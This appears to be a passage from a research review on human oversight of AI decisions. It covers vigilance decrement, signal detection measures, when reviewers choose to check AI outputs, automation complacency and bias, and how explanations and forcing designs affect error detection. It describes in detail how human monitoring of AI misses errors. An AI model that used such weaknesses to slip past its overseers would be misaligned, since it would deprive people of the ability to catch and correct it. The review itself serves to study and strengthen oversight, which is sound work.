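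Psychologists have since found this vigilance decrement in many tasks, but they disagree about what declines. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that watchers became more conservative, meaning less willing to report a signal. The same year, Jane Mackworth and a colleague found a fall in d′, which measures sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from non-signals. John Swets reviewed the research in the 1970s and found that the criterion for reporting a signal consistently became stricter, whereas a fall in sensitivity was uncommon and was about 20% when it occurred.

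Raja Parasuraman then proposed that sensitivity falls only when events come at least once every 2.5 seconds and the watcher must compare each one with a standard held in memory. A 1995 review of 42 studies found a loss of sensitivity in many other tasks. Much of that evidence may come from the way researchers calculate d′, the measure of sensitivity. *Beyond detection rate* explains that if watchers raise hardly any false alarms to begin with, the false-alarm rate can barely fall, so a stricter criterion can look like lost sensitivity.

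Suppose a watcher's true d′ is 4 throughout a session, and the cut-off rises from 3 in the first half to 3.5 in the second. The hit rate falls from 84% to 69%, and the false-alarm rate from 0.13% to 0.02%. But with 300 harmless events in each half, the watcher will probably raise no false alarms in either. A false-alarm rate of zero makes the calculated d′ infinite, so researchers often count half a false alarm instead of none, which gives a rate of 1 in 600 here. The calculated d′ then drops from 3.9 to 3.4, although the watcher can still tell the events apart equally well.

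A third possibility is that people stop attending for a while, because they look away, daydream or doze. During a lapse they detect nothing and raise no false alarms, which can look like a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. Researchers can separate the three explanations by varying how obvious the signals are, because a person in a lapse misses even obvious ones. The first such study that Klein and Feltmate describe found all three changes, but when the method was applied to a much larger set of data, the evidence favored lapses over lower sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate still think sensitivity may fall in some tasks, and they doubt that any single explanation will cover every task.

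The decrement probably matters more for monitoring than for reading a queue of cases. In most vigilance experiments the signal disappears after a moment, but *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical scan stays in view until the reader moves on. An insurance claim does too. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when signals remain visible. That conclusion may be too optimistic for long documents, because a reader whose mind wanders can turn the page without taking it in.

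### Breaks, pace and feedback

The accounts lead to different advice. If lapses are the main problem, short and frequent breaks should help. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people who were interrupted for 30 seconds every five minutes showed much smaller declines in both detection and speed. Rest should also help if fatigue has reduced sensitivity. But a watcher may have become conservative simply by learning how rare the signals are, and a break would not undo that learning. An analysis of 30 studies supported the learning explanation, finding that people expect too many signals at first and gradually report fewer.

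A slower pace should help most when sensitivity falls because events come too fast to compare with a remembered standard. Showing the standard on the screen, such as the policy beside the claim, would remove the need to remember it. Slowing the work would not by itself correct a conservative criterion, and it could give a bored reviewer more time to daydream. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several attempts to make people search more thoroughly that did not eliminate the effect, including forcing them to wait before answering and showing them which parts of the display they had not yet looked at.

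When researchers asked people which item most resembled the target, instead of whether a target was present, the effect of rarity disappeared. But people then have to choose an item in every case, even when no target is present. When other researchers also asked whether the chosen item was a target, the effect returned.

Feedback can improve reviewers' performance or make it worse. Mackworth's watchers sustained their performance better with feedback, perhaps because it kept them engaged. But in the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, telling people after every search whether they were right made them even less willing to report a target when targets were rare. Most of the messages only confirmed that there had been nothing to find. In a simulated breast-screening task, feedback that exaggerated the number of missed cancers made people too ready to report one. If reviewers miss errors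 because their criterion for reporting them is too strict, they need to hear about their misses in particular, but an organisation can only tell them about misses it has discovered. Seeded errors are one way around this, because the organisation already knows where they are.

Training can also give reviewers the wrong threshold for objecting. In one of Madhavan and colleagues' experiments, some participants trained on X-rays of bags that all contained a weapon. When they then screened bags of which 20% contained unfamiliar weapons, they wrongly objected to 42% of the safe bags. Participants who had trained with weapons in 20% of bags wrongly objected to only 2%.

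### Inaccurate and unfair outputs

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to people who oversee AI. They argue that oversight is effective only if people reliably detect errors and can then intervene. They propose measuring both sensitivity and response bias, their term for the criterion. An overseer with low sensitivity needs better evidence or more expertise, while one who can see the errors but rarely objects may need different incentives or a better idea of how common errors are.

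The design of an AI system can shift people's criterion, their threshold for what counts as enough evidence, without changing overall performance. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares systems that recommend an answer with systems that help a person weigh hypotheses. People given a recommendation judged it together with the case itself, and it shifted their threshold. When the system instead helped them weigh hypotheses, their threshold stayed close to that of people working without AI. An organisation that tracked only accuracy could overlook this difference, even if one system led people to miss more of the serious errors.

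Langer and colleagues count unfair outputs as errors alongside inaccurate ones, but unfairness is harder to score. A biopsy can settle whether a scan shows a tumour, but someone must choose a standard of fairness before a loan decision can be called unfair. Suppose a bank's system applies the same income rule to everyone and rejects far more applicants from one district. A reviewer who thinks fairness means applying the same rule will approve these rejections, and one who thinks it means similar approval rates will object. Whether the objection counts as a hit or a false alarm depends on the bank's standard.

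Even when reviewers agree on a standard of fairness, a single case may not contain the evidence they need. If the unfairness is a difference in how groups are treated, a reviewer who sees one rejected application at a time has almost nothing to go on, and their d′ is close to zero. A more suspicious reviewer would only raise more objections at random. To detect the pattern, the reviewer has to see comparable applications side by side or the approval rates for each group.

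## When a reviewer decides to check

A reviewer who can spot an error may still choose not to look for it. Checking takes time, most decisions turn out to be right, and the reviewer usually has other work to do. Economists treat checking as a choice in which people weigh the time and effort against what they expect to gain. On this view, people check a system less as it becomes more reliable, so making a system more accurate can sometimes let more errors through.

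### The checking rule

Suppose a reviewer can approve a decision at once or check it first. Checking pays if

chance of an error × loss from an error × chance of finding it > cost of the check

The verification cost, on the right, is the time and effort needed to establish whether a decision is correct. It rises as a reviewer tires, and many explanations are designed to reduce it.

Suppose an undetected error takes 100 minutes to fix later, and a one-minute check finds 60% of errors. If 2% of decisions are wrong, a check saves 0.02 × 100 × 0.6 = 1.2 minutes on average, more than the minute it takes. The check misses 40% of the errors, so 0.8% of all decisions are undetected errors. If the developers then halve the error rate to 1%, a check saves only 0.6 minutes, less than it takes. A sensible reviewer stops checking, and undetected errors rise from 0.8% to 1% of decisions.

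With 50,000 decisions a day, reviewers used to spend 833 hours a day on checks, and the 400 errors they missed wasted another 667 hours. With the better system, nobody checks, and 500 undetected errors waste 833 hours. This saves 667 hours a day, although 100 more errors get through. An organisation that loses time to both checks and errors should prefer the better system, but a customer affected by one of the extra errors may not.

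The reviewer in this example stops checking when the error rate falls below 1.67%. Every system with an error rate between 0.8% and 1.67% therefore lets through more errors than the system that is wrong 2% of the time. False alarms raise this threshold. If the reviewer wrongly objects to 2% of good decisions and each objection takes ten minutes to resolve, the benefit of a check at the 2% error rate drops from 1.2 minutes to just over one minute, barely more than the time the check takes.

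Missed errors jump suddenly in the example because the reviewer either does the whole check or skips it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) instead lets people choose how much effort to put into checking, and each extra bit of effort finds fewer new errors. In one version of the model, the chance of finding an error is 1 − e^(−αs), where s is effort and α is the person's skill at detecting errors. If one minute finds 60% of errors, α is about 0.92 per minute. The table applies this formula to the same example, for a reviewer who stops when further checking would take more time than it saves.

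| Error rate | Errors that slip through with a one-minute check or none | Best length of an adjustable check | Errors that slip through with the adjustable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.0% | 1.7 minutes | 1.1% |
| 2% | 0.8% | 0.7 minutes | 1.1% |
| 1% | 1.0% | No check | 1.0% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | No check | 0.5% |

With an adjustable check, the number of errors that get through stays the same as the system improves, until the system is so good that the reviewer stops checking. After that, it falls. Improving the system from 5% errors to 2% saves the reviewer a minute per decision, but just as many errors reach the customer. Most real checks are probably between adjustable and all-or-nothing, because a reviewer can choose how carefully to read a file but has to open it first, which takes a fixed amount of effort.

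### Whose loss it is

Reviewers weigh their own loss from an error, which may be much smaller than the loss to everyone else. If an error wastes 100 minutes in total but only 10 of the reviewer's, the one-minute check saves the reviewer time only when more than one decision in six is wrong.

Huang and colleagues study how the interests of a worker and an institution can conflict in this way. Their worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI, or give it to an AI and check the result. Checking adds

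(1 − p_a) × [(b + ℓ) × p_w − C_w] × φ(s) − C_v(s)

to the worker's expected payoff. Here p_a and p_w are the chances that the AI and the worker do the task correctly, b is the worker's benefit from success, ℓ is the loss from failure, and C_w is the cost of doing the task by hand. The chance of detecting an error with effort s is φ(s), and C_v(s) is the cost of that effort. This is the checking rule with one refinement. Finding an error is worth less if the worker must spend a lot of time redoing the task, or may get it wrong again.

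In the model, a small improvement in the AI can abruptly change the worker's behaviour. In Huang and colleagues' illustrative values, the worker gains 8 from success, loses 6 from failure, and succeeds 75% of the time by hand. Suppose that doing the task by hand costs this worker 2.5, that the AI is free, and that the worker cannot spot its mistakes. Working by hand is then worth 2 to the worker, who does better by handing the task over once the AI succeeds more than 57.1% of the time. If the AI improves from 57% to 58%, the worker stops doing the task by hand and the success rate falls from 75% to 58%. The worker is slightly better off, but the institution's payoff falls from 6.75 to about 3.1 under the stakes Huang and colleagues assign to it.

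The worker knows exactly how good the AI is, so no bias is involved. Huang and colleagues find that access to AI can make workers more valuable to the institution if they are good at detecting AI errors, and less valuable if they are poor at it.

### Complacency and automation bias

Psychologists usually describe reduced checking as a failure of attention. Automation complacency means checking a system less because it has been reliable. Automation bias means following a system's output instead of examining the evidence oneself.

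Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the varying one. When watching for malfunctions was the only task, people noticed the routine's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied.

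The last finding fits the checking rule, because people have less time and attention to spare for a check when they also have to steer an aircraft. But the rule depends on how reliable a system is, and in this experiment it mattered whether that reliability changed. Perhaps people who have seen a system get worse keep watching in case it happens again, whereas those who see steady performance have no reason to revise their opinion of the system.

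Later research produced similar findings. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias. They concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and practice alone does not eliminate it. Automation bias leads people to overlook problems that the system fails to flag and to act on its advice when the advice is wrong. They found that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias.

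*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) reports a field experiment with 181 professional recruiters that tested whether better AI makes people try less hard. Recruiters who received higher-quality AI recommendations assessed job applications less accurately than those who received lower-quality ones. Those with the weaker AI spent more time on each application and were less likely to simply accept its choice. If reviewers do worse work with a better tool, their reduced effort has outweighed the improvement in the tool. This result goes further than the worked example above, where the better system let more errors through but saved time overall.

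These findings don't show whether people check too little. Someone who checks a reliable system less than an unreliable one is following the rule. To call that person complacent, a researcher has to know how much checking would have been worthwhile, which depends on the losses from errors as well as the error rate. Automation bias is harder to excuse when the contrary evidence is already in front of the person, because looking at it takes almost no effort.

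### Grades labelled as AI

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) made the evidence very easy to check. They asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a student's exercise that had already been marked 5 out of 10 and to give their own grade. A list showed which of the five answers were correct. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so a fair grade was 8 and the mark was too harsh. For others, only one was correct, so a fair grade was 2 and the mark was too lenient. The researchers also randomly assigned teachers to be told that the mark came from a colleague or that it came from an AI grading system.

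Goulas and colleagues found that teachers corrected harsh marks less when they believed the marks came from an AI rather than a colleague. On average, they ended up 1.6 points from the fair grade when they thought an AI had given the mark and 1.4 points when they thought a colleague had. The gap was 0.3 points, or 22%, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. For lenient marks, the AI label made no significant difference. Teachers ended up about 1.8 points from the fair grade with the AI label and 1.9 with the human one, though the researchers could not rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

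The effort of checking cannot explain much of this, because the teachers only had to count the correct answers. They apparently gave the suggested mark some weight even though they could work out the right one. The suggestion itself mattered more than its label, since teachers who thought they were correcting a colleague also stopped well short of the fair grade on average.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let the AI's harsh marks stand because they considered it competent. In their statistical analysis, perceived ability accounts for 73% of the label's effect. But the teachers rated the grader's ability after choosing their own grade, so those who had just left a harsh mark in place had a reason to think well of the grader. The explanation also fits poorly with the finding that teachers rated the human grader as more able than the AI for both harsh and lenient marks.

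*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes studies in which physicians frequently dismissed accurate AI suggestions in favour of their own first impressions. Mahdavi et al. (2026) found that cardiologists rejected an AI tool's recommendations at high and uneven rates, mostly because they thought it had not considered the patient's history and other illnesses. Cardiologists who had more confidence in AI tools needed to be surer of their own diagnosis before they overruled one. Rejecting good advice also wastes a reviewer's attention, and an organisation that urges its reviewers to be more sceptical may see them reject more good advice as well as miss fewer errors.

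### Rational inattention

A reviewer chooses both whether to check and what to find out. The checking rule covers only the first choice, because it assumes the reviewer already knows what the check consists of. Models of rational inattention, which began with the work of the economist Christopher Sims, cover both. In these models, a person can investigate any question as precisely as they like, but whatever they learn uses some of their limited attention.

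The usual measure of what they learn is the reduction in Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If someone thinks the possible states of the world have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy of their belief is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

The entropy H is 0.693 for two equally likely states, but only 0.056 if one of them is 99% likely. The effort an investigation takes is the entropy before it minus the average entropy afterwards, multiplied by a number that reflects how demanding attention is. Starting from even odds, evidence that makes the person 90% sure one way or the other reduces entropy from 0.693 to 0.325, so the effort is 0.368 times that number. Becoming completely sure would take 0.693 times that number.

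In these models, AI advice first shifts the person's beliefs, and the person then decides how much to investigate before acting. They maximise the expected payoff of the action minus a penalty for the effort of investigating. Advice that saves them effort can reduce how much they learn, so whether the final decision improves depends on whether the advice makes up for the investigation it replaces.

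Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024) found that advice never makes decisions worse on average in a simple case with two states, two actions and equal stakes. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, proved that the result holds for any problem with two states, whatever the actions and payoffs, and for a broad family of cost measures that includes entropy. With only two states, there is only one question to investigate. Advice can change how much the person investigates by making one state seem more or less likely, but it cannot divert them to a different question.

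The proof does not cover the example in which a better system let more errors through, even though each decision there is either right or wrong. It assumes that people can give any amount of attention, with the effort depending on how uncertain they are, whereas the reviewer in the example can only do the one-minute check or nothing. Suppose that 2% of decisions are wrong, and an AI tool sorts the decisions into two equal groups, one with 1% errors and the other with 3%. This reviewer will check the second group and skip the first, and the errors that slip through will rise from 0.8% to 1.1% of all decisions. With the adjustable check in the earlier table, the same sorting would not let more errors through.

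### Advice that ends an investigation

The guarantee does not hold with three states, even under the entropy cost. Chen and colleagues give the example of a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient. Treatment has a payoff of 1 if the patient is low-risk (a 30% chance), −3 if the patient has a condition that makes treatment harmful (60%), and 3 if the patient is severely ill (10%). Not treating always has a payoff of 0. One unit of entropy costs one unit of payoff.

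Treating everyone would have an average payoff of −1.2, so without further information the doctor should treat nobody. But it is worthwhile for the doctor to run some tests, at an average cost of 0.244, and treat the patients who seem likely to benefit. The average payoff from treatment is then 0.364, which leaves 0.120 after subtracting the cost of the tests.

An AI then becomes available that detects severe illness perfectly. If it reports severe illness, the doctor treats the patient without tests. If it does not, the patient has a one-third chance of being low-risk and a two-thirds chance of being harmed by treatment. The doctor could run tests to tell these two cases apart, but would now gain at most a payoff of 1 for a third of these patients.

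In this model, a doctor whose default is not to treat should test only if the average of e^(payoff from treating), taken over the possible states, is greater than 1. Before the AI's report, the average is 0.3e¹ + 0.6e⁻³ + 0.1e³, or about 2.85. After a report of no severe illness, it is ⅓e¹ + ⅔e⁻³, or about 0.94. Testing is then no longer worthwhile, so the doctor stops testing and leaves all these patients untreated.

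Working out the doctor's best policy for 1,000 patients shows who gains and who loses.

| Patient | Number | Payoff from treating | Treated without AI | Treated with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 300 | 1 | 133 | 0 |
| Harmed by treatment | 600 | −3 | 9 | 0 |
| Severely ill | 100 | 3 | 86 | 100 |

The AI helps 14 severely ill patients whom the doctor would have missed, and spares 9 patients a harmful treatment. But 133 low-risk patients no longer get a treatment that would have helped them a little. The total payoff from treatment falls 17.6%, from 364 to 300, even though the AI never makes a mistake and the doctor responds to it sensibly.

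The doctor is better off, because the average payoff after the cost of testing rises from 0.120 to 0.300. Chen and colleagues leave out that cost when they judge the quality of the decision, arguing that the person who investigates often bears it privately and others cannot easily observe it. A hospital that pays for the tests, or that could use the doctor's time for other patients, might reasonably prefer to have the AI. With an entropy cost, advice can never reduce the payoff after costs, but Chen and colleagues found another measure of cost under which it can.

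An automated decision can often be wrong in more than one way. A refund, for example, may be for the wrong amount or go to the wrong person. If a very reliable fraud detector raises no alarm, the reviewer can almost rule out a wrong recipient and may decide that the rest of the file isn't worth reading. The reviewer would then miss wrong amounts that they would have found while looking for fraud.

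### Advice that diverts attention

Advice can also make decisions worse while the person continues to investigate. In a second example from Chen and colleagues, someone sorts cases into three serious categories and one routine category. Correctly identifying a serious case is worth 30, and correctly identifying a routine one is worth 5. Of 1,000 cases, 620 are routine and the rest are divided evenly among the serious categories. Each unit of information, measured by entropy, subtracts 100 from the payoff.

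Without AI, the person concentrates on telling the serious categories apart and never classifies a case as routine. They put about 153 of the 380 serious cases in the right category. The AI then divides the cases into a group of 800, 70% of them routine, and a group of 200, 30% of them routine. In the larger group, it now makes sense to call most cases routine, and the person puts less effort into recognising the serious ones. Under the best policy in this model, they correctly identify about 480 routine cases but only 72 serious ones.

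The total value falls by 0.6%, from about 4,594 to 4,567, because the gains on routine cases almost offset the losses on serious ones. An organisation that monitored only the total would hardly notice the change, and one that monitored the share of cases classified correctly would see a large improvement, from 15% to 55%. Either would have to measure accuracy separately for each category to find that reviewers had become less than half as good at recognising serious cases.

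Chen and colleagues proved that advice cannot make decisions worse in their sorting problems if every category has the same stakes or there are fewer than four categories. They also showed that wherever advice can do harm, making it gradually more informative can first lower the quality of decisions and then raise it. Slightly informative advice may discourage a reviewer from investigating without being good enough to replace the investigation. Making advice easier to interpret can lower the quality of decisions for the same reason.

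These proofs show that the problem can happen, but not how often it does. The people in the model know all the probabilities and draw the right conclusions from the advice. Real reviewers do neither, and their mistakes could make the problem better or worse. Chen and colleagues recommend that organisations record whether reviewers still run tests, search for evidence and open files after an AI has given its advice, as well as what they finally decide.

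### Making people think first

If people choose not to check, a designer can try to make them check through cognitive forcing, which means interrupting their quick judgement so that they have to think about the case. Doctors have used checklists and pauses before a diagnosis for this purpose.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to replace and what to use instead, and explained its suggestion with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. A quarter of the time, it misidentified the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing another.

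Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, sometimes with the AI's confidence level. Others used one of three forcing designs, which required them to make their own choice before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. The results below are for choosing which ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
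|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct choices when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think made them less likely to follow the AI's wrong suggestions and more than three times as likely to answer those questions correctly. But they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Their overall accuracy also did not improve, so they probably did slightly worse when the AI was right. When Buçinca and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the participant also chose the best replacement, the forcing designs no longer significantly reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions.

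The task paid $2.50 for about 15 minutes, and only the best performer in each batch received a bonus, of $3. A mistake did not affect most participants' pay, so under the checking rule they had little reason to be careful. A design that makes people answer first removes some of the effort of checking, because they already have their own answer when they see the AI's suggestion. A 30-second wait may not have the same effect, because people may not spend it thinking about the question.

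People who liked and trusted the system less also did better when its suggestions were wrong. A company that picks the design its users prefer may therefore get the one that produces the most misplaced trust. Buçinca and colleagues found some evidence that forcing helps people more if they enjoy thinking hard. When the AI was wrong, both those who enjoy it and those who don't became better at choosing the right ingredient to replace, but only those who enjoy it clearly improved on the stricter measure of a correct answer.

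### The heart-sound trial

A later trial tested whether answering first would help people with medical training notice that an AI had stopped working properly. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues recruited 48 participants for *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026). They describe the participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, also shown as graphs, and classified them as normal or abnormal. An AI also classified the sounds, and the researchers told participants that it had been 96% accurate in testing.

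They then made the AI worse. It was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For those last ten, the graphs also came from different recordings than the sounds, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard each recording. The other half had to classify each recording first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's.

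Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, participants who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer at the start. With 24 people in each group, the size of that difference is very uncertain, but the results show no sign of the benefit that Schlicker and colleagues had predicted.

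Participants' first answers did not become less accurate as the AI got worse, so they could still classify the sounds on their own. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers. Each time someone changed their answer to agree with the AI, they had checked the sound correctly and then replaced their correct answer with a wrong one.

This was more reasonable than it looks. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and disagrees with an AI that is right 96% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that the AI is the one that is right is

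(0.96 × 0.20) ÷ (0.96 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.80) = 86%

A doctor who believed the stated accuracy should therefore usually have deferred to the AI. If the AI's accuracy had dropped to 50%, the same calculation would give 20%, and the doctor should have kept their own answer. Making people think about each case does not help them much if they are wrong about how reliable the system is.

Few participants noticed the decline. Afterwards, six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 reported it when the researchers asked whether the system had changed. Their trust in the AI fell only slightly, from 3.4 to 3.0. Those who answered first became less confident in their first answers, though these were as accurate as before. They seem to have taken the growing number of disagreements as evidence that they were wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) likewise report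 in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

Participants did not always follow the AI. In the first block they were less accurate than it was, so they must have overruled it on some recordings it had classified correctly. In the last block, following it every time would have given them a score of zero. Schlicker and colleagues point out that the trial was unlike medical practice in that the AI deteriorated very quickly and always in the same order, and participants knew almost nothing about the patients beyond their age group and sex.

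Frequent disagreement with the AI could have warned the doctors that it was inaccurate. A doctor who is right 80% of the time should disagree with a 96% accurate AI on about two recordings in ten, with a 50% accurate one on five, and with one that is always wrong on eight. Reviewers working through one case at a time may not keep count. But if they record their own answers before they see the system's, software can count the disagreements and alert someone when they become more frequent, even if it cannot determine which answer is right.

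## Explanations that make a single decision easier to check

Some explanations help a reviewer verify a decision by making a check quicker or more likely to find an error. Others only make the decision more persuasive, so the reviewer thinks an error is less likely, whether or not there is one.

Under the checking rule, reviewers in the earlier example stopped checking when the error rate fell to 1%, because a one-minute check saved only 0.6 minutes on average. Suppose an explanation cuts the check to 0.4 minutes and reviewers still find 60% of errors. Checking is worthwhile again, and undetected errors fall from 1% of decisions to 0.4%. Across 50,000 decisions a day, reviewers spend 333 hours on checks, and the 200 errors they miss waste another 333 hours at 100 minutes each, compared with the 833 hours that errors wasted when nobody checked. The result is similar for a reviewer who can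 adjust the length of the check, with undetected errors at 0.44% of decisions.

A persuasive explanation can cancel this gain. If it leads reviewers to believe that only 0.5% of decisions are wrong when the true rate is 1%, a check seems to save just 0.3 minutes, so they skip it and miss every error. An explanation can also make a check faster by making it less thorough. At a 1% error rate, a 0.4-minute check is worthwhile only if it finds more than 40% of errors.

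### The maze experiments

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested similar reasoning in five studies with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to find which of four possible exits from a maze was the right one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw an explanation, a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. The researchers measured overreliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. Someone guessing at random would accept 25%.

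In the first study, half of the 340 participants did a mixture of easy mazes on a 10-by-10 grid and medium ones on a 25-by-25 grid, while the other half did hard mazes on a 50-by-50 grid. Without the path, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones. The path clearly reduced overreliance in hard mazes, where it also improved accuracy, but had no clear effect in the others. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that a path saves little effort when the maze is easy to solve. The evidence that the path helps in hard mazes is stronger than the evidence that it doesn't help in easy ones, because the estimate for easy mazes was too uncertain to rule out an equally large effect.

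In the second study, 170 new participants read the path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who had seen the path highlighted, and about as many as people who had seen no explanation. Both explanations described the same path, so the difference came from the extra effort of tracing the directions through the maze.

In a study of 114 people solving hard mazes, each participant earned a bonus of one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was larger. The highlighted path again reduced overreliance.

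Another 76 people chose between doing a maze with only a suggestion, for 100 credits, and doing it with an explanation as well, for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower payment over five choices to find the amount at which each person valued the two options equally. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. The stakes were tiny, since 19 credits were worth about two cents in medium mazes, but people preferred the explanations that saved them the most work.

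Together, the studies suggest that people decide whether to check an answer partly by weighing effort against reward. But the highlighted path was an unusually good explanation, because it always showed exactly how the simulated AI had reached its answer, and a wrong answer always left a visible fault.

### Explanations that allow verification

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. They compare solving a maze to a class of computing problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. A person may have to search every passage to solve a maze, but can check a proposed path by following it. The person can then accept the answers that pass and save their effort for those that fail.

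A decision can be right even if its explanation fails a check. If a path through a maze crosses a wall, the explanation is wrong, but another path may lead to the same exit. A hurried reviewer has a worse problem when an explanation such as Cigna's mismatched codes is true and easy to confirm but the decision is wrong.

The most common explanations in research on AI advice show which features of a case influenced the system most. For example, a system that judges whether a review is positive might highlight the words that most affected its judgment. Such explanations may help a developer find out why the system goes wrong, but they seldom help a reviewer tell whether a particular answer is correct. People can also easily explain away a feature that looks odd.

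Fok and Weld collected 29 results from studies of people making decisions with AI explanations. They asked whether the person and AI together did better than either alone, which researchers call complementary performance.

| Did the explanation allow verification? | Results | Team did better than the person or the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 5 |
| No | 24 | 3 |

In the three exceptions, teams that saw only the AI's answer and its confidence also did better than the person or the AI alone, so the explanations may have added nothing. The five successes were the maze task, two tasks in which people answered factual questions, and two in which they could ask the system about its reasons.

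This pattern depends on Fok and Weld's judgment of which explanations allowed verification, which is not always obvious. They counted written reasons for an answer as verifiable in a trivia task but not in a test of logical reasoning. The tasks also differed in other ways, and many of the failures involved predictions that nothing in the file could settle, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. Their standard for success is also demanding, since an explanation might help people catch more errors without making the human-AI team better than the AI alone.

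People can still make a bad decision when a suggestion is easy to check. The Greek teachers, for example, gave the suggested mark some weight even though they could check it by counting.

### How much reasoning to show

Even relevant information can make a decision harder to check. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments for the US Army Research Laboratory in which people supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles. When the convoy approached a possible hazard, a software agent called RoboLeader suggested a different route, which the participant accepted or rejected. Six of the 18 suggestions over three half-hour missions were wrong. Participants also watched camera feeds for threats and answered questions from their commander.

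Each experiment had 60 participants in three groups. The first group saw only the suggestion. The second also saw a reason, such as a possible roadside bomb. The third saw the reason and how many hours earlier the hazard report had arrived. Everyone received messages from the commander with the information needed to judge the suggestion, including whether a hazard had cleared.

In the first experiment, the map showed hazards only on the convoy's current route. In the second, it also showed hazards on the suggested route, and RoboLeader gave longer reasons, which listed the hazards on both routes and how heavily it had weighted each one.

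| Average number of mistakes per person | No reason | Reason | Reason and time of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| First experiment: right suggestions rejected, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Second experiment: wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Second experiment: right suggestions rejected, out of 12 | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |

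In the first experiment, people given a short reason accepted almost two-thirds fewer wrong suggestions. They could probably tell from the reason which of the commander's messages to compare with the suggestion. Adding the time of the report undid most of the benefit. Wright and colleagues think the time was ambiguous, since participants had to decide for themselves what a report's age implied, and that this led them to defer to the agent. In the second experiment, the three groups did not differ significantly in how many wrong suggestions they accepted.

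People accepted fewer wrong suggestions in the second experiment, but they also rejected far more right ones. In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well people tell wrong suggestions from right ones. If rejecting a wrong suggestion counts as a hit, the group averages in the first experiment give a rough d′ of 1.4 without a reason and 2.2 with one. In the second experiment, d′ was about 1.5 with or without a reason. The fuller map seems to have made people more willing to reject suggestions without making them better at spotting the wrong ones. *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (Wright, 2016), a dissertation on the same experiments, likewise reports that people with more information about the routes rejected more suggestions, however much of the agent's reasoning they saw. The comparison between experiments is weaker than the comparisons within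 each, because the participants, the map and the messages all differed.

Participants in the first experiment may have accepted bad suggestions because a needless detour seemed harmless. The researchers had told them that the alternative route was at least as safe as the original. Participants' opinions were also a poor guide to which display worked best, since the group that saw a short reason made the fewest mistakes but gave the agent the lowest scores for trust and usability.

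### When withholding information helps

Economists have shown that leaving out accurate information can sometimes improve decisions. In *Attention Management* (2020), Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei study a sender who wants a reader to make good decisions. Only the reader bears the effort of learning, and the reader decides how much of the available information to take in. If there is only one issue to learn about, the sender should provide everything. With several issues, the sender may do better by withholding information about one so that the reader pays attention to another.

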